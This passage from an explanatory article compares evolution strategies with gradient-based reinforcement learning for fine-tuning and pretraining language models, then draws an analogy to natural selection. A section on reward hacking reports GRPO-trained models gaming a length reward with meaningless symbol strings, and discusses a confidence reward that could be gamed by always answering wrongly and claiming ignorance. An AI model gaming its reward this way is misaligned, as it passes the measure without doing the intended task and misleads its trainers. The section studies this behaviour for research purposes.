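4. Multiply each copy's disturbance by its rescaled score, average the 30 products, and add a small multiple of the result to the weights.

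The program adds random numbers to the weights one layer at a time and later subtracts them, so it never needs to store a second model. Qiu and colleagues left out the mirrored pairs of random changes, the ranking of scores and the modern optimiser that Salimans and colleagues had used on robots and Atari games. The small population was the biggest surprise, since earlier ES work had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with a few million weights.

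### Results on an arithmetic puzzle

Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The models trained on 200 puzzles and took a test of 2,000 others. The first version of the paper, from September 2025, gave these accuracies:

| Model | Weights | Before fine-tuning | Best of PPO and GRPO | ES |
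|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 3.2% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for ES on every model, but for PPO and GRPO they chose the best of four settings on each model. This shows that ES needs little tuning, but four settings are few to try for PPO and GRPO, which are sensitive to this choice.

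The revised version of February 2026 added two more reinforcement learning runs with a widely used software library. These raised the best reinforcement learning result on the 3-billion-weight Qwen model from 32.5% to 43.8%, which cut the lead of ES from 28 points to 17. The weaker baselines had therefore exaggerated the advantage of ES, but it still came first on all seven models.

The first version also claimed that ES was more sample-efficient, usually reaching the same accuracy as reinforcement learning with less than 20% as many answers. This was surprising because ES had needed more data than policy gradients on most Atari games. The revision drops the 20% comparison and no longer lists sample efficiency in its abstract, but it keeps the learning curves. Every method had the same budget, which for ES was 3 million answers (500 rounds in which 30 copies each answered 200 questions),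 and ES is ahead throughout. The curves still support the claim that ES is more sample-efficient than these baselines on Countdown, but a figure such as 20% depends heavily on how good the baselines are.

### An independent comparison

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), of the University of Miami and Harvard, have since compared the two methods in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3, a newer model, on four tasks. They tuned the settings of both methods and again used 30 copies and 200 training examples per task.

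| Task | Before fine-tuning | GRPO | ES, 100 rounds | ES, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

With 300 rounds, ES beat GRPO on all four tasks, but only by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Its 4-point lead on Countdown was far smaller than in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, possibly because the model was newer or GRPO was better tuned. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, but it does confirm that 30 copies are enough for ES to match a standard gradient-based method on small tasks.

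### Harder mathematics and Sudoku

In the revised paper, Qiu and colleagues also compared ES with three published reinforcement learning projects on mathematics, all using models with about 7 billion weights. They describe ES as competitive in mathematics, a much weaker claim than they make for Countdown.

They also had no separate validation set, which researchers normally use to decide which saved version of a model to report. Instead, they picked versions of the ES model that did well on the test problems. One came from round 336, and another came from round 192 because it had the best score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Choosing this way tends to inflate a score, since some of the chosen version's apparent advantage is luck. Qiu and colleagues say the practice is common in this literature, so the rival scores may have the same bias.

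A 3-billion-weight model solved 2% of 4 × 4 Sudoku test puzzles before ES training and 66.5% after it, though the paper's main table gives the second figure as 69.5%. Training ran for 2,500 rounds, and in every round 32 copies of the model answered 800 puzzles each, for a total of 64 million answers. That is a lot of computation for a task that a short conventional program can solve perfectly, but the result shows that ES can keep improving a model over thousands of rounds.

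### Reward hacking and variation between runs

A model can earn a high reward without doing what its trainers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Qiu and colleagues tested for this by rewarding a 7-billion-weight model only for short answers. The closer an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, the higher the reward, even if the answer was wrong.

Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols, unless a large enough penalty was added for departing from the original model's behaviour. Models trained with ES never did this, even without the penalty, and their rewards were about as high. Over four runs with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the rewards was 0.004 to 0.008 for ES and 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO, on a scale from 0 to 1.

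Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. GRPO samples every token from the model's probabilities, so it has many chances to happen to produce a symbol that earns a reward. ES improves the average score of many copies of the model with altered weights, and a trick that works only for one exact setting of the weights will fail in most of them. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment was tiny, with two training questions (3 + 5, and whether penguins can fly) and eight test questions.

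Averaging over copies would not protect against every kind of hack either. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used ES to teach models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They warn that rewarding only accurate predictions encourages hacking, because a model can get a perfect score by always answering wrongly and saying that it doesn't know. Such a general habit would probably survive small changes to the weights. Their reward therefore gives 2 points for a correct answer that the model claimed to know, 1 point for any answer that it claimed not to know, and 0 points for a wrong answer that it claimed to know.

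With this reward, a 3-billion-weight model was wrong on 30% of the questions it claimed to know, down from 54%. The experiment also uses one of ES's strengths, which is that it can train on a score that depends on several separate answers without tracing that score back to individual tokens.

### How thirty directions can be enough

These results are surprising given the alignment formula. With 30 directions and 3 billion weights, the expected alignment between the ES estimate and the true gradient is √(30 / 3,000,000,000), or 0.01%. If every weight mattered equally, ES would need about 100 million times as many steps as gradient descent, so its 500 rounds would achieve almost nothing.

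The penalty depends on the effective dimension k, the number of directions that matter, so ES needs only about 1 + k/30 times as many steps as training with exact gradients. If k is 300, ES needs 11 times as many, and 500 rounds of ES would be worth about 45 steps with exact gradients. Fine-tuning can work with so few copies only if k is tiny compared with the number of weights.

Before anyone tried evolution strategies on large language models, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) showed in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that adjusting a small set of numbers, each of which changes many weights at once, can work as well as adjusting all the weights separately. Qiu and colleagues mention this only as a possible reason why they could use a small population.

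Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, develop the idea further in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*. They argue that a small number of steeply curved directions accounts for most of the improvement. This would also explain why, with both GRPO and ES, the reward often rises, peaks and then falls if the settings stay the same. The steep directions improve quickly, while random errors in the many other directions build up slowly and eventually undo part of the gain. *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), a summary on Cognizant's website, adds that larger models have a lower effective dimension in this sense, which would make them easier to fine-tune.

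### Where the errors go

If only a few directions matter, almost all of each ES update is noise. Hoy and colleagues tested this by measuring how far fine-tuning had moved the weights from their starting point. In directions that don't affect the task, an ES update is a random step, and after T rounds the accumulated distance should be about

α √(dT / N)

where α is the learning rate, d the number of weights and N the number of copies. Their settings were α = 0.00075 and N = 30, and the model had about 4 billion weights. They trained it on the four tasks one after another, with 100 rounds for each:

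| Tasks completed | ES distance expected from noise alone | ES distance measured | GRPO distance measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.8 |

The formula for pure noise predicts the distance the weights moved to within 1%. The useful part of the change, which raised the accuracy on Countdown from 20.5% to 75.1%, is too small to noticeably affect the total distance. By the same formula, a single round of ES moves the weights by about 8.7, several times as far as GRPO moved them in all four tasks combined. Qiu and colleagues had similarly found that the sizes of the weight changes in their Countdown models were almost the same as those of a random walk.

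The model can tolerate this change in its weights because it tolerates the larger perturbations used to make each copy. With σ = 0.0015, each copy lies a distance of about 95 from the weights it came from. After 100 rounds, the fine-tuned weights were still closer to the starting point than the first 30 copies had been. Those copies worked well enough for their scores to be useful.

But the noise did some damage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge unrelated to the fine-tuning, the model scored 77.5% before training and 77.0%, 76.2%, 74.6% and 73.8% after each of the four tasks with ES. With GRPO it ended at 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, however, the model gained 2.2 points with ES and lost 1.3 with GRPO. When Hoy and colleagues ran ES for 300 rounds per task, the model also became much worse at tasks it had learned earlier.

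This disagrees with Qiu and colleagues' result that ES changes a model's behaviour less than GRPO does. They measured the change on the kind of question they had trained on, where Hoy and colleagues also found a smaller change under ES after the first task. But on other tasks, ES typically caused larger changes than GRPO. Averaged over three runs, the change on other tasks was 53% as large as the change on the training task under ES and 23% as large under GRPO, though the ES figure varied greatly between runs. A gradient-based update mostly leaves unrelated abilities alone because it changes few weights by much. About 88% of the weights barely moved under GRPO, compared with 2% to 4% under ES.

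### Random guesses near the pretrained weights

If ES can work with 30 random directions, some random changes must be useful on their own. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) measured how common they are. Gan also worked on *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. The paper defines solution density as the probability that a random change with σ = 0.005 improves a model's score on a task by at least a given margin.

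They made 1,000 random changes to the weights of each of several Qwen-2.5 models, which had between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. Solution density, the share of changes that improved the score by at least a given margin, rose steadily with model size for every margin they tried. In the small models, almost every change made the score worse. In the larger models, many changes improved it, and on some tasks most did.

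Curvature can explain why the frequency of improvements is informative. The slope alone makes a random change as likely to help as to harm, but each curved direction raises the loss slightly. With many such directions, these increases add up until nearly every random change does harm. Frequent improvements therefore suggest that the curved directions are few or only weakly curved compared with the slope, which is also when ES needs few copies.

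Gan and Isola then dropped the repeated updates. Their method, RandOpt, makes thousands of randomly altered copies of a pretrained model, scores each one, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers to each new question by vote. On a cluster of 200 processors, it raised a 7-billion-weight model to 70% on Countdown in 3.2 minutes, using 2,000 copies. With the same amount of training computation, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES on tasks from mathematics to chemistry.

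That comparison needs qualifying, because RandOpt answers each question 50 times, once with each copy of the model, while PPO and GRPO usually answer once. When Gan and Isola also let the models from PPO, GRPO and ES vote 50 times, each reached about 79% on Countdown. RandOpt did much worse with one copy than with 50. Voting helps RandOpt because the good copies have different strengths. A change that improves a model's arithmetic often makes it worse at chemistry, and two copies with similar scores can fail on different questions.

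Second, some of the gain comes only from better formatting. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, RandOpt raised a 3-billion-weight model's accuracy from about 56% to 86.7%. The original model had already solved about 60% of the questions gained, but had written its answers in a format that the automatic marker rejected. The rest were real corrections. Much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting, so this is a weakness of the benchmark as much as of random search. It helps explain why random changes improve scores so often, since a small change can be enough to make a model put its answer in the right place.

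### Solving a problem in several attempts

Besides matching GRPO's accuracy with one answer per question, ES could also be useful for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as a computer program with tests. A user can then ask for many answers and keep any that works, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, August 2026) compared ES with reinforcement learning on this measure, using models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, the two were typically equal at two answers per question, and ES was ahead with more. With enough answers per question, the untrained Qwen-2.5 models overtook those trained by reinforcement learning, but they never overtook the ES models. The ES models also had an advantage on harder mathematics over published models that other groups had trained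 by reinforcement learning.

To find out why, they counted the problems that each 7-billion-weight model had gained or lost compared with the original model on three sets of mathematics problems:

| | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| ES | 84 | 24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 52 | 106 |

Reinforcement learning raises accuracy on single answers largely by making the model more reliable on problems it can often solve already. This concentrates probability on a few kinds of answer and can eliminate rarer correct ones. On more than a quarter of the problems it could no longer solve, the model gave almost the same wrong answer every time. ES models gave more varied wrong answers, so further attempts were more likely to succeed. ES also overtook reinforcement learning when the models chose one answer by majority vote, which doesn't require checking the answers.

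This result depends on which methods ES is compared with. Hayes and colleagues compared it only with more standard versions of reinforcement learning, though they discuss several that try to preserve variety, such as one that trains a model to produce a diverse set of answers. Most of the researchers work in the lab that developed this form of ES, and the study needs an independent replication. It found that ES loses less knowledge, but only in mathematics, the subject of the training, so this finding is compatible with the decline in general knowledge that Hoy and colleagues measured.

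### The pretrained starting point

All of these experiments started from weights trained by gradient descent, and ES or random guessing then made comparatively small changes to what the model could do. This is the most important limit on what the experiments show about evolutionary search. Few directions in weight space matter in fine-tuning because pretraining has already given the model its vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge, and what remains is mostly to make the model use them.

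Gan and Isola tested how much RandOpt depends on pretraining and model size. Without pretraining, it scored close to zero on Countdown at every model size. It also failed to improve GPT-2, an early language model with 0.1 billion weights, and only slightly improved a model with 0.5 billion. Accuracy rose quickly from about 1.5 billion weights upwards.

They saw the same pattern in a much simpler network that predicts how a curve continues. They gave it the beginning of a straight line and made 1,000 random changes to its weights. Without pretraining, the changes hardly affected the shape of the prediction, and no prediction came near the line. When the network had been pretrained on waves, lines and several other shapes, the changes produced many kinds of continuation, and the best ones followed the line closely because the network had already learned similar shapes. When it had been pretrained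 on straight lines alone, it already predicted the line almost perfectly, so random changes didn't help.

It is less clear how far random search can take a model beyond what it learned in pretraining. RandOpt's gains levelled off as Gan and Isola increased the number of guesses and the size of the model. They suggest that further progress may require moving to weights further from the pretrained ones, where good solutions could again be too rare to find by guessing.

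## Pretraining a language model from scratch by evolution strategies

In the fine-tuning experiments, gradient descent had done most of the training before ES started. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small language model by ES from random weights. They tried up to 1,048,576 altered copies per update on a single GPU, the type of chip used for most neural network training. To do this, they first had to greatly reduce the computing resources needed to run each copy.

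### Why so many copies were impractical

A GPU does arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from its memory. An H100, a chip common in AI data centres, can do about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but move only 3.35 trillion bytes in the same time. To be fully used, it must do about 300 operations for every byte it moves.

When people run a language model without training it, the GPU stays busy by using the same weights for many inputs at once. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has a matrix (a table) of 67 million weights, which the GPU reads once and multiplies by hundreds of input vectors together. Sarkar and colleagues calculate that 324 vectors are enough to keep the chip busy.

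Standard ES loses this advantage because every copy has its own altered matrix. The GPU does only one multiplication and one addition with each number it fetches from that matrix, so it does less than one operation per byte however many copies it runs. One solution is to give each copy hundreds of inputs, as Qiu and colleagues did when each of their 30 copies answered 200 questions. But most of the computation then goes into scoring a few random directions precisely, which leaves little for trying more.

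### Two thin matrices instead of one large one

Sarkar and colleagues call their method EGGROLL (Evolution Guided General Optimisation via Low-rank Learning). For each copy and each layer, it draws two short lists of random numbers, a and b, and changes the weight in row i and column j by σaᵢbⱼ. In the layer above, 16,384 random numbers determine the changes to all 67 million weights. A more general version adds up r such products, where r is the rank, but a rank of 1 usually works well.

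The GPU never has to write out the full matrix of changes. Suppose that a is (1, −1), b is (2, 1) and the input is (3, 1). The matrix of changes has the rows (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and multiplying it by the input gives (7, −7). We get the same answer by multiplying b by the input, which gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, and then multiplying a by 7. For weights M and an input u, the output of a copy is therefore

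Mu + σa(b·u)

The GPU computes Mu for all the copies in one large multiplication, then adds a correction for each copy that takes little compute. At a width of 8,192, the GPU needs 352 copies to be fully used, compared with 324 inputs for the unaltered model. EGGROLL ran at up to 91% of the speed of the unaltered model, and for large networks and populations it made training over a hundred times faster than standard ES.

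EGGROLL also makes the update faster. In the digit experiment, adding up all the disturbances, weighted by their scores, took 90 seconds per update. EGGROLL computes this weighted sum with a single multiplication of two matrices, one holding every copy's a times its score and the other every copy's b. Each disturbance has a very restricted form, but their sum is not restricted in this way when there are at least as many copies as the layer is wide.

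In wide layers, low-rank perturbations estimate the gradient almost as accurately as full-rank ones. Kaya and Hashemi proved that the squared error of ordinary ES on an m × n weight matrix is proportional to mn + 1, and that using perturbations of rank r adds only 2(m + n + 1)/r to that factor. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 1, this increases the squared error by 0.098%. Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL, which uses low-rank perturbations, with ordinary ES on 16 reinforcement learning tasks. EGGROLL did better on seven, about as well on seven and worse on two.

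### Training with a million copies

The language model, EGG, is a recurrent network that reads text one character at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory of what came before. It has six layers of 256 units and about 4.9 million weights. Each weight is an 8-bit integer from −127 to 127, which suits the H100 because it runs 8-bit integer arithmetic fastest. Rounding is awkward for backpropagation, but ES can train the integer weights directly.

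Sarkar and colleagues trained EGG on MiniPile, a small collection of varied text. In each step:

1. EGGROLL makes mirrored pairs of copies, and both members of a pair read the same 100 characters. The whole population shares 16 sequences of text, so with 1,048,576 copies, 32,768 pairs read each sequence.
2. Each copy's score depends on how much probability it gave to the characters that actually came next.
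3. EGGROLL reduces the result of each pair to +1, 0 or −1, according to which member did better.
4. It multiplies each pair's disturbance by this number and adds up the results. Where the total for a weight is large enough, the weight moves up or down by 1. The other weights stay the same.

The share of weights that change falls from nearly 100% at the start to about 6% after 1,000 steps. The copies keep their memory from one step to the next and reset it at the end of each document.

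EGG's best test loss was 3.40 bits per byte, with the largest population. Sarkar and colleagues also used backpropagation to train a transformer (the usual type of language model) with six layers of 256 units, also with 16 sequences per step, and it reached 3.58. EGG needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation. With a population of two, equivalent to MeZO's single mirrored pair, EGG did much worse.

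### How good is 3.40 bits per byte?

Bits per byte measure how badly a model predicts the next byte, which in English text is usually one character. Guessing evenly among the 256 possible bytes gives 8 bits, and each bit less means the model gives the right byte twice the probability on average. EGG's 3.40 bits correspond to a typical probability of 9.5% for the right byte, and the transformer's 3.58 bits to 8.4%.

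A competent model does much better than either. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) reports that a recurrent network with 8.3 million weights, trained by backpropagation, reached about 1.47 bits per byte in 50 GPU-hours, which corresponds to a typical probability of 36% for the correct byte. That work used different text, from educational web pages, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the text can't explain all of a difference of almost two bits. EGG therefore beat a transformer that had learned little. The EGG experiment shows that ES can train a language model from random weights, but not that it can train a good one.

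The 180-fold difference in GPU-hours may also understate how much more computation ES needs. A million forward passes per step take about 22,000 times as much computation as backpropagation on 16 sequences, if a forward pass takes the same amount in both networks. The ratio in GPU-hours is probably lower because 16 sequences leave most of a GPU idle and because EGG's integer arithmetic is fast. Backpropagation could have processed many more sequences per step in little extra time.

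Chaubard and colleagues also reproduced EGGROLL's pretraining, with 32-bit weights instead of 8-bit ones. They compared it with a similar method that also tests mirrored pairs but disturbs all the weights independently, by equal steps up or down. That method uses far fewer copies and gives each one 64 sequences of 1,024 bytes. All the models had about 8.4 million weights:

| Method | Copies per update | Updates | GPU-hours | Bits per byte |
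|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGGROLL | 1,048,576 | 7,400 | 141 | 3.19 |
| Independent disturbances | 128 | 30,000 | 152 | 2.89 |
| Independent disturbances | 512 | 1,320 | 150 | 3.04 |
| Independent disturbances | 2,048 | 839 | 148 | 2.89 |

With independent disturbances, populations of 128 and 2,048 copies reached the same loss with the same total computation, although the larger population made far fewer updates. This fits the theory that a larger population reduces the number of updates needed but not the total computation.

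EGGROLL came last, but the methods differed in more than their type of perturbation. The networks also had different designs, and the rival method trained its output layer with exact gradients, which are easy to calculate for the last layer. Both remained far behind backpropagation, which was more than one bit per byte better with a third of the GPU-hours. Chaubard and colleagues conclude that their methods "do not show a training advantage over backpropagation on this task".

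### Spending computation instead of data

Sarkar and colleagues present increasing the population as a way to learn more from limited text by using more computation. In a separate experiment, they varied the number of sequences per step from 4 to 1,024 and the population from 16 to 1,048,576. For a given population, adding sequences lowered the loss only until there was roughly one for every 4,096 copies. With only four sequences, a population of 262,144 did almost as well as one of 1,048,576.

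This pattern makes sense because a larger population reduces only the error from the random directions, and more text reduces only the error from the small sample, so increasing just one eventually stops helping. By this rule, a million copies could have used about 256 sequences per step, but the main experiment used only 16, which left much of their computation unused.

Using more computation to learn from less text would be useful if text were scarce and computation plentiful. But backpropagation can do this too, by making several passes over the same text or training a larger network on it. A fair test would give backpropagation the same number of GPU-hours as ES, which used 180 times as many.

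### What the theorems guarantee

Sarkar and colleagues also proved that the average ES update approaches the true gradient as networks grow, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, where d is the number of weights. Changing each weight by about σ moves the network a distance of about σ√d. This distance then goes to zero, so the score changes almost linearly between the original network and its copies. The score must be smooth near the current weights but can have jumps elsewhere.

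We can see why the limit is 1/√d from an example. Suppose that the score is

x₁ × (A + C(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²))

where the x's are the weights, all currently zero, and A and C are constants. The gradient for x₁ is A. The average ES update for x₁ works out at A + Cσ²(d + 2), because x₁ itself adds 3Cσ² and each of the other d − 1 weights adds Cσ². If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, the error disappears as d grows. If σ equals 1/√d, the error tends to C. If σ shrinks more slowly, the error grows without limit.

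EGG's settings are a borderline case for the theorem. At the start of training, the disturbances were a sixteenth as large as the weights, a ratio that Sarkar and colleagues recommend for every size of model. The theorem assumes that the length of the weight vector stays fixed as the network grows. In those units, EGG's σ is 1/(16√d), which shrinks as fast as 1/√d but no faster, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the error disappears. The error may still be small, and in the example it would be about C/256.

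EGGROLL's restricted disturbances need a stricter condition on σ, without which the weights can move in the wrong direction. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a score for which EGGROLL with rank 1 moves the weights away from the best point, even when the update is averaged over infinitely many copies. With rank 2, the weights moved towards it. The problem arises only when the disturbances are large enough for the score to depart from a quadratic function, because EGGROLL's average update on a quadratic is exactly the gradient. Kaya and Hashemi designed the example to show this failure, but rank 1 worked well in their experiments on language models.

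These theorems all describe the average update, so a finite population still has sampling error. With EGG's 524,288 pairs and 4.9 million weights, the alignment formula gives an expected alignment of at most 31%, compared with 0.05% for a single pair. The real figures are probably lower, because EGGROLL keeps only the sign of each pair's result.

According to the theorems, a larger population brings the update closer to the exact gradient for the same 16 sequences, so ES with small disturbances should at best do about as well as gradient descent on the same network. EGG's lead over the transformer therefore probably came from its recurrent design or update rule, not from ES itself. Training the same design by backpropagation, with ordinary decimal weights, would help settle this.

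### Fine-tuning with EGGROLL

Sampling error matters much less in fine-tuning, where few directions affect the task. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-weight model on the Countdown puzzle and reached 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for GRPO in the same time on the same GPU. This model, a recurrent network from the RWKV family, needs little memory per answer, so EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, while GRPO could generate only 64. On a standard transformer with 4 billion weights, EGGROLL and a published reinforcement learning run both averaged 41.4% on five mathematics tests, up from 28.0%.

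Kaya and Hashemi's version does not use mirrored pairs. In 14 comparisons with EGGROLL at equal training time, on models with up to 14 billion weights, it did significantly better in 11 and never did significantly worse.

### What a frontier model would need

EGGROLL reduces the computation for each perturbed copy of the model but hardly changes how many copies an accurate gradient estimate needs. Chaubard and colleagues point out that both the number of copies and the computation per copy grow in proportion to d, the number of parameters, so the computation per update grows with d².

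EGG used about one pair of copies for every nine weights. At the same ratio, a model with a trillion weights would need about 108 billion pairs, or 216 billion forward passes, per update. Backpropagation on 10,000 sequences takes about as much computation as 30,000 forward passes, so ES would take about 7 million times as much. The largest training runs already occupy whole data centres, so no plausible improvement in hardware would make up the difference.

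The requirement would be lower if the effective dimension k grew more slowly than d. Thirty copies were enough to fine-tune models with billions of weights because k was small. In pretraining, k seems to be larger. Given enough text, EGG was still improving when the population grew from 262,144 to 1,048,576, which suggests that very many directions mattered even in a network of 4.9 million weights. Larger models have more to learn, so k probably grows with them, but these experiments don't show how fast.

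At this scale, ES would still have the advantage of needing little communication. Sarkar and colleagues pack five pair results into one byte, so the results of a million copies take about 100 kilobytes, whatever the size of the model.

Chaubard and colleagues tried to avoid the d² problem by sorting the training text into groups by topic and training a separate small network on each. Each network has its own score, so random changes to the other networks' weights add no noise to its gradient estimate. In theory, splitting a model into four equal networks cuts the squared error of the estimate to a quarter, and they measured a reduction by a factor of 4.02. Two networks with 8.4 million weights in total reached 2.54 bits per byte in 150 GPU-hours, compared with 2.89 for a single network.

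Splitting the model further gave diminishing returns, because each network was smaller and couldn't learn from the text the others trained on. Eight networks reached 2.47 bits per byte in 700 GPU-hours. With 256 networks of the same total size, the loss was 2.42 bits per byte after 41,900 GPU-hours, almost one bit worse than backpropagation had achieved in 50 GPU-hours.

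## How natural selection assigns credit

ES needs huge populations for pretraining because each trial returns a single score for millions of weights. Natural selection has the same problem. A human genome has about 3 billion positions, and a person's number of children is one number that reflects all of them, along with a good deal of luck. Genes are not scored separately. For example, a rabbit with a gene for sharper eyesight may still die young because of a weak heart, and its copy of the eyesight gene dies with it.

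Selection can still separate the effects of different genes, because a population contains many individuals with different combinations of them. If rabbits with the eyesight gene leave more offspring on average than rabbits without it, the gene becomes more common.

### Recombination as credit assignment

That average is a fair test of a gene only if the gene appears alongside many different sets of other genes. In sexual species, recombination makes this happen. When an animal makes egg or sperm cells, it mixes the two sets of chromosomes it inherited from its parents and puts a random half of the material into each cell. Each offspring therefore has a new combination of genes, and over the generations each gene appears alongside many others.

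Suppose that a useful variant A (a version of a gene) adds 0.1 to an animal's expected offspring, and a harmful variant B takes away 0.3. Half the population has A, half has B, and animals with neither have a score of 1. The apparent effect of A depends on how often the two occur together:

| Share of A's carriers that also have B | Average score with A | Average score without A | Apparent effect of A |
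|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.88 | +0.04 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.94 | −0.08 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 |

At 50%, the two variants are independent, so selection credits A with exactly its own effect. At 80%, A becomes rarer even though it is useful. ES depends on the same kind of independence, which it gets by drawing each weight's random change separately.

Recombination makes variants independent again, at a speed that depends on how close together they are. If two variants are on different chromosomes, the association between them halves every generation. If they are close together on one chromosome and recombination separates them in 1% of births, halving the association takes about 69 generations. Selection can remove a useful variant long before then.

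Biologists call this Hill–Robertson interference, and fruit flies provide good evidence of it because some regions of their genome hardly recombine. Haddrill, Halligan and colleagues (2007), in *Reduced efficacy of selection in regions of the Drosophila genome*, compared the genomes of two fruit fly species and found signs that selection is much less effective in regions without recombination, where harmful mutations have accumulated. They explain that selection at one site increases the role of chance at neighbouring sites, making good mutations there less likely to spread and bad ones more likely. *A model of Hill-Robertson interference caused by purifying selection* (2025) lists further signs of poor adaptation in such regions, including fewer helpful changes to proteins. Castellano, Coronado-Zamora and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Evolution Is Substantially Impeded by Hill–Robertson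 Interference in Drosophila*, used 6,141 genes to estimate the effect across the whole genome and found it large. McGaugh, Heil and colleagues (2012) report in *Recombination Modulates How Selection Affects Linked Sites in Drosophila* that regions that recombine more also have more genetic diversity.

Recombination gives each gene credit for its average effect across many combinations with other genes, and it breaks up good combinations as readily as bad ones. It therefore works best when the effects of genes roughly add up. R. M. Friedberg's program-writing machine had the same weakness because it rewarded each instruction separately.

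### The Price equation and the ES update

George Price published an equation in 1970 that splits any change in a population's average into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a trait, such as height, and z̄ is its average in the population. Relative fitness, w, is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average number. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. Δz is the average difference in z between an individual's offspring and the individual. E is the average over the population.

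For example, two plants are 10 and 12 cm tall and leave 1 and 3 offspring. The average number of offspring is 2, so their relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5. The covariance between relative fitness and height is (0.5 × −1 + 1.5 × 1)/2, or 0.5. If the offspring are exactly as tall as their parents, the average height rises from 11 to 11.5 cm. If they are 0.2 cm shorter than their parents because the soil has got worse, the second term is −0.2 and the average rises only to 11.3 cm.

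The first term, which describes selection, has the same form as the ES update. Suppose that a population consists of N copies of a network with weights θ + σεᵢ, and that each copy leaves offspring in proportion to its score Fᵢ. The relative fitness of copy i is Fᵢ/F̄, where F̄ is the average score. If the random changes add up to zero, as they do with mirrored pairs, the two updates are:

selection: Δθ = (σ / NF̄) Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

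ES: Δθ = (α / Nσ) Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

The two updates are equal when the learning rate α is σ²/F̄. In the plant example, θ is 11, σ is 1 and the scores are 1 and 3, so α is 0.5 and ES also moves the average by 0.5. Because σ² is the variance of each weight, selection behaves like ES with a learning rate set by the amount of variation in the population.

When Hoy and colleagues fine-tuned language models with ES, they divided the scores by their standard deviation and used a learning rate half as large as σ. By the same algebra, each update was as large as the one natural selection would produce among the 30 copies if the standard deviation of offspring numbers were half their average.

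The match covers only one step and only the selection term. It leaves out three things:

- Transmission. After each update, ES discards all the copies and makes new ones around the blended weights. In a living population, offspring inherit their own parents' traits, changed by mutation and recombination. Some genes also cheat. In mice, a group of genes called the t haplotype damages sperm that don't carry it, so it reaches far more than half of a male's offspring and can spread even though it harms the mice.
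- Finite populations. The number of offspring depends on luck as well as fitness. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, give the example of a single individual with a 1% advantage. In a standard model of a population, its variant has a 99% chance of dying out. ES also has noisy scores, but it doesn't lose a good direction for ever because of one unlucky round.
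- Changing environments. ES usually optimises a fixed score. In nature, the fitness of a trait can change with the weather, the predators and the rest of the population, so selection can keep changing a population without making it better adapted.

The Price equation is always true because it is a rearrangement of the definition of an average. Frank (2025) derives it this way in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* and calls the result a notational description of change. If taller plants leave more offspring purely by luck, the covariance between height and number of offspring is still positive. The match with ES is therefore informative only when the trait affects fitness, as a network's weights affect its score.

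### Lande's equation

Organisms have many traits, and selection on one can change others. In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande described this with

Δz̄ = Gβ

where z̄ is now a list of average traits. The list β, called the selection gradient, contains the change in relative fitness for each unit of each trait, with the other traits held constant. G is a table of heritable variation. Its diagonal entries show how much each trait varies for genetic reasons, and the other entries show how strongly pairs of traits vary together. The equation follows from Price's selection term if we fit a straight line to fitness as a function of the traits, count only the differences that offspring inherit, and assume that inheritance itself does not shift the average.

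Take a lizard population in which body size and leg length each have a genetic variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. Larger bodies raise relative fitness by 0.2 per unit, and longer legs have no effect of their own:
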